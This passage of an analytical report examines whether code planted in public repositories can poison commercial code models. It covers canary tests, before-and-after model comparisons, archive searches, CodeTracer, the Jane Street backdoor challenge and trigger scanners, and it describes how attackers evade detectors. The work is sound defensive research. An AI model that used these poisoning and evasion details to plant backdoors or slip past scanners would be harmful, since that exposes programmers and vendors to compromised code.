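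The same repositories may work poorly as training poison. FakeGit's operators copied existing projects, and near-deduplication tends to drop copies and keep the more popular original. The malware sat in downloadable files, which a code corpus would probably leave out, so a model could learn only the surrounding text. That text could still reach web crawls after GitHub removes the repositories, because more than 600 listings on AI tool registries pointed to the campaign and some reproduced its descriptions. Even then, a model that learned to recommend a FakeGit project would help the operators only if they kept the project's download link working until the model's release.

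## What monitoring could settle the question

Nobody has publicly confirmed that code planted in a repository changed a commercial model. Sceptics take this as a sign that the attack doesn't work, but the weight of the silence depends on how likely a successful attack would have been to come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent belief that an attack has already succeeded. If p is that belief and d is the chance that a success would have become public by now, the belief after hearing nothing should be

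p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The belief falls only to 28 per cent if d is 10 per cent, but to 4 per cent if d is 90 per cent.

For a successful attack to become public, someone has to notice the bad output and someone has to trace it to planted training data. If there is a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 20 per cent chance of the second, d is 10 per cent. Tracing seems to be the harder part. The Solana trader noticed his loss quickly, but outsiders still can't say for certain where ChatGPT got the address.

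Compared with other attacks, few people are looking for poisoning in commercial code models. Security firms constantly scan new packages, which is why PyPI removed the fake DeepSeek packages within an hour. Outsiders cannot do the same for a commercial model because only the vendor has the weights and the training corpus, and a vendor that found poisoning would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

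The value of d also depends on the attacker's aim. Customers may come across a planted recommendation, but a hidden trigger may never fire in front of anyone who would recognise the result. The absence of reported attacks is therefore some evidence against planted recommendations but very little against hidden triggers. Better monitoring would make a future absence of reports more informative, and some kinds could also measure the links in the attack directly.

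### Canaries

A canary is a harmless, unique marker that researchers publish so that they can later test whether a model trained on it. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, used invented facts. They made up Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different passages about it. They then checked whether a model trained on those passages gave the original version a higher probability than 1,000 altered ones, such as a Heritage Pie from France. For a model that shows only its answers, they could ask where the dish came from.

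The same design would work in code repositories. Researchers could describe an invented library and choose details, such as the name of its settings file, at random from a long list. Comparing the chosen canary with the others they might have drawn would give them a sound baseline. Tests of whether a model knows a real file lack this baseline, because researchers have no identical model that never saw the file. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that keeping false alarms at 1 per cent requires the true canary to rank in the top 1 per cent of possible canaries.

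Researchers could publish 20 canaries, each with 100 possible answers, and ask a later model about all of them with web search switched off. A model guessing at random would get 0.2 right on average, and two or more right only about 1.7 per cent of the time. Two correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the vendor had collected the files, kept them through cleaning and trained a model that remembered them.

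If the model recalls none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that such a canary gets through is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14 per cent

An attacker who plants hundreds of files could still succeed within that bound. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300 canaries. The bound also applies only to repositories like the ones the researchers used, so they would need separate groups of canaries that differ in popularity and duplication, as in the test suggested earlier for The Stack v2. They could place one group in established projects whose maintainers agreed to take part.

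The main weakness of this test is that a zero could mean the model saw the canary and forgot it. Cui and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and it reliably remembered the invented dish only when they planted at least 256 documents. More text in the corpus weakened the effect. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found the same weakening, but also found that the effect held when the model grew along with the dataset, as commercial vendors' models usually do.

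Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by training an open model on the same canaries. If it recalled 80 per cent of them and the commercial model recalled none, the upper limit on the chance that a canary was collected and survived would be about 14 / 0.8, or 17 per cent, assuming that the two models remember equally well. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a partial version of this experiment, in which researchers planted markers in the training set of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and later detected them. But the team training the model cooperated, so the experiment didn't test collection.

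Another complication is that some developers have a language model rephrase code before training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its canaries remained detectable after full paraphrasing, with a score above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the paper took the strength of its canaries from earlier literature, so this is weaker evidence than a test on a trained model.

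An invented disease called bixonimania shows why researchers must switch off search when they test what a model learned in training. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two fake preprints on 26 April and 6 May. Futurism lists Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity among the assistants that treated the disease as real. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, says that chatbots did so within weeks, which again suggests that they found it through search and not in training. ChatGPT first said the disease was probably made up, then called it real a few days later. An answer that changes this fast is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

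The episode also raises an ethical problem, because researchers cited the fake papers in peer-reviewed work even though the preprints thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. Canaries in code should therefore be trivial facts that nobody would act on, in files that a human reader could recognise as a test. Even then, hundreds of files per canary would clutter GitHub, so researchers should probably ask GitHub's permission.

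### Dated comparisons

A canary tests whether planted code could get into a model. To find out whether code from a particular campaign did, researchers can compare models trained before and after the campaign began. If an address from the campaign appears only in the later models' output, they may have learned it from the planted code. If the earlier models produce it just as often, their output must be a guess, since they were trained before the campaign existed.

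The Solana case suits a before-and-after comparison because the thieves' two domains date from around September 2024 and the end of 2024. Chen and colleagues first tested four 2024 models with training cutoffs before August 2024. Those could be the "before" group, and models with 2025 cutoffs would be the "after" group. With search switched off, researchers would ask every model for a script that buys tokens through Pump.fun and count how often each domain appeared.

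The number of tries matters because a model might produce the address only rarely. If an older model never gives it in 300 tries, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 1 per cent. If a newer model then gives it in 15 of 300 tries, or 5 per cent, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But training on the thieves' files is only one possible cause. News reports about the theft also printed the domain, so a newer model could have learned the address from a warning. Researchers would have to look for details that only the planted documentation contained, such as the names of its request fields. As controls, they would also need to ask about real services that launched at about the same time, to see whether the newer models had learned anything from that period, and about invented services, to see how often the models guess.

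Chen and colleagues' results can't settle this question, because their 2024 and 2025 models received different requests. Vendors also retire old models, so researchers lose the "before" group they need for comparison. Someone would have to save current models' responses to a fixed set of requests now, so that later researchers could use them as a baseline for campaigns that haven't started yet.

### Searching the archives

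An attacker who plants hundreds of files leaves them in public, at least for a while. If GitHub later removed them, researchers could still search the copies in Software Heritage, the archive behind The Stack v2.

Monitoring should work best for planted web addresses. The attacker can vary the program around the address but has to repeat the address, or the model won't learn it. Researchers could list every web address that occurs in many otherwise different files, then keep those that first appeared recently, in repositories from new accounts, and that point to a service rarely mentioned elsewhere. If a search of the whole archive found no such addresses, large campaigns of this kind would look much less likely.

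Planted insecure code is far harder to find, because ordinary programmers write the same insecure settings. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on planted files from eight published attacks. For one flaw, the scanner CodeQL missed 47 to 100 per cent of the planted files, depending on the attack, and missed all of them for four of the eight attacks. A language model asked to identify the planted files missed 62 to 89 per cent. Grouping the files by how a model represents them internally did no better.

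False alarms would be as big a problem as misses. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean file in 2,000 would flag about 392,000 of the 784 million files in The Stack v2, and a person would have to judge each one. An archive also doesn't contain everything a vendor collects. Finding a cluster of planted files would show that someone had tried the attack, but not that any model had learned from it.

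### Tracing a bad completion back to its source

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, which starts with a harmful suggestion that a user has already reported. A language model first summarises the unsafe behaviour in the suggestion, leaving out details such as variable names. CodeTracer then splits every training file into functions, compares each function with the harmful code, and keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches. Finally, the language model checks each of those files for the same unsafe behaviour.

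CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the planted files in tests on CodeGen models fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In a test with 8 million clean files, it missed no more than 2 per cent. It missed 5 per cent when attackers padded the planted functions with irrelevant code, and 2 per cent when they added comments to mislead the language model.

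CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is a tiny share of the 80,000 files, but only 20 were planted, so most of the flagged files were clean. In one typical case, it flagged about 20 planted files and 40 clean ones. The false-positive rate is low mostly because the second step discards all but 500 files before the language model judges any of them. In the typical case, the model flagged about 8 per cent of the roughly 480 clean files it judged.

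Some of those clean files may contain the same flaw without anyone having planted it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three flaws in the study are common in ordinary code. CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the bad suggestion, so it would presumably find some even if nobody had poisoned the model. The researchers assume that a backdoor caused the suggestion and that the user reported it honestly, so the tool alone can't establish that an attack took place.

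A vendor could settle whether flagged files caused a model's behaviour by retraining it without them. When Gao and colleagues removed the files that CodeTracer had traced, the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 17 to 89 per cent, fell to 3 per cent or less. If the files also came from linked accounts, the vendor would have a strong case that someone had planted them. Retraining is practical for a model fine-tuned on 80,000 files, but repeating a commercial pretraining run to test one suspicion would be prohibitively expensive. A vendor could try the test on a smaller model instead.

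Only the vendor can do any of this monitoring, since CodeTracer needs the training files. Gao and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model is clean, so they didn't test files that entered during pretraining.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Testing the finished model for bad behaviour works reasonably well for a planted recommendation, because a tester only needs to ask about the right subject. A hidden trigger is harder to find, because the tester has to include a cue he doesn't know. If one ordinary coding request in 10 million contains the cue, someone who sends a million requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it even once. He would then have to distinguish that one insecure answer from the insecure code that clean models also write.

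*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, so the trigger may not be a phrase.

A 2026 contest gave some idea of how hard finding backdoors is. Jane Street, a trading firm, put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find them. It also supplied a smaller model for practice. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants had the complete weights and could see the models' internal activity, far more access than a commercial vendor's customers get. They also knew that the backdoors existed.

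About 15 people solved the practice model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. According to Jane Street's update, as reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. Kruger (2026) claims in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three, which conflicts with that update.

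False leads were also a problem. One contestant, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, noticed that the first model wrote insecure password checks when its instructions mentioned certain years, and proposed dates as the trigger. The difference in the code was real, but the trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that someone testing a commercial model for poison could easily make the same mistake.

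Researchers have better methods when they can inspect the model's internals. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three patterns that the company's scanner relies on. Poisoned models tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data when prompted with the special markers from their chat format. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. An incomplete trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one.

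*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same formula as for the canaries. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

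*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on the suspect model repeating its poison. It trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored how well the top ten matched the real trigger, with 1 as a perfect score. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on one version of the measure, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. But the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method would work less well for an auditor whose prompts had nothing near the trigger.

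Another method, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, without running the suspect model, and looks for the word whose processing changed most. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who penalised this signal during training defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. An outsider who only publishes files can't do that, so this weakness matters less here. A larger obstacle is that the method needs a clean earlier version of the model, and a vendor whose pretraining data contained the poison may not have one.

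None of these scanners is well suited to detecting a planted recommendation. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger makes no sense when the attack has none. It also reports that BAIT, an earlier scanner, missed poisoned code models and flagged clean ones because code is so regular. Its own scanner, CodeScan, looks for vulnerabilities instead. CodeScan doesn't need the model's weights, so it is more relevant to commercial models, but it would still miss many planted recommendations.

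### What vendors would have to disclose

Most of these tests would be easier, or more conclusive, if vendors took part. The summaries they publish under European and Californian law leave out the details an outsider would need to check whether a vendor collected a particular file. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* attributes part of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, a reason unrelated to poisoning.

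Rules on security and incidents probably won't fill the gap either. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning where appropriate, but a general coding assistant wouldn't usually count as high-risk. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model recommended a thief's web service to a few hundred programmers probably wouldn't qualify.

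Vendors could provide much better evidence without publishing their corpora. They could let researchers submit a file's fingerprint and learn whether the file was in the training data, as people can already do for The Stack v2. Researchers running canary tests could then distinguish whether a file was collected and survived cleaning from whether the model memorized it. Vendors could also report how many clusters of suspected planted files they removed and the results of running a backdoor scanner on their own models. Microsoft has both a scanner and a commercial code model, so it is well placed to be the first to report such results.

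A vendor's statement that it found no poisoning is only as informative as its search was thorough, and the same arithmetic applies as for public silence. A vendor that searched its corpus for planted addresses, scanned the model and let an outside auditor check the work would have a much higher d than one that had merely received no complaints. A confirmed case would be far more informative, provided that the vendor published the planted files, the model's output and the result of training without those files.

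The table shows how much each result should change the view of someone who is unsure. The percentages start from the same 30 per cent probability that an attack has already succeeded, and the other entries are judgements.

| Result | Whom it favours | How far it should move them |
|---|---|---|
| Continued silence, with monitoring as weak as it is now | Sceptics | Hardly at all, from 30 to about 28 per cent if d is 10 per cent |
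| A commercial model recalls none of 20 canaries | Sceptics | A little. The chance per canary could still be 14 per cent |
| It recalls several canaries from new repositories without stars | Proponents | A lot on whether planted code gets in, very little on whether anyone has attacked |
| It recalls canaries only from established projects | Sceptics, mostly | Moderately. The attacker would need a trusted project |
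| Older models give a suspect address as often as newer ones | Sceptics | Almost completely for that case, since the older models must be guessing |
| Only newer models give it, along with details unique to the planted files | Proponents | Most of the way for that case |
| A full archive search finds no suspicious clusters of addresses | Sceptics | Moderately for planted addresses, hardly at all for insecure code |
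| A scanner finds nothing in a commercial model | Sceptics | To about 5 per cent for fixed-output backdoors if it works as well as on small models, which nobody has shown |
| A scanner or tester finds a working trigger | Proponents | A lot, though an insider or an accident of training could also explain it |
| A vendor traces bad output to planted files, and it disappears after retraining without them | Proponents | Almost completely on whether the attack can work, less on how often it does |
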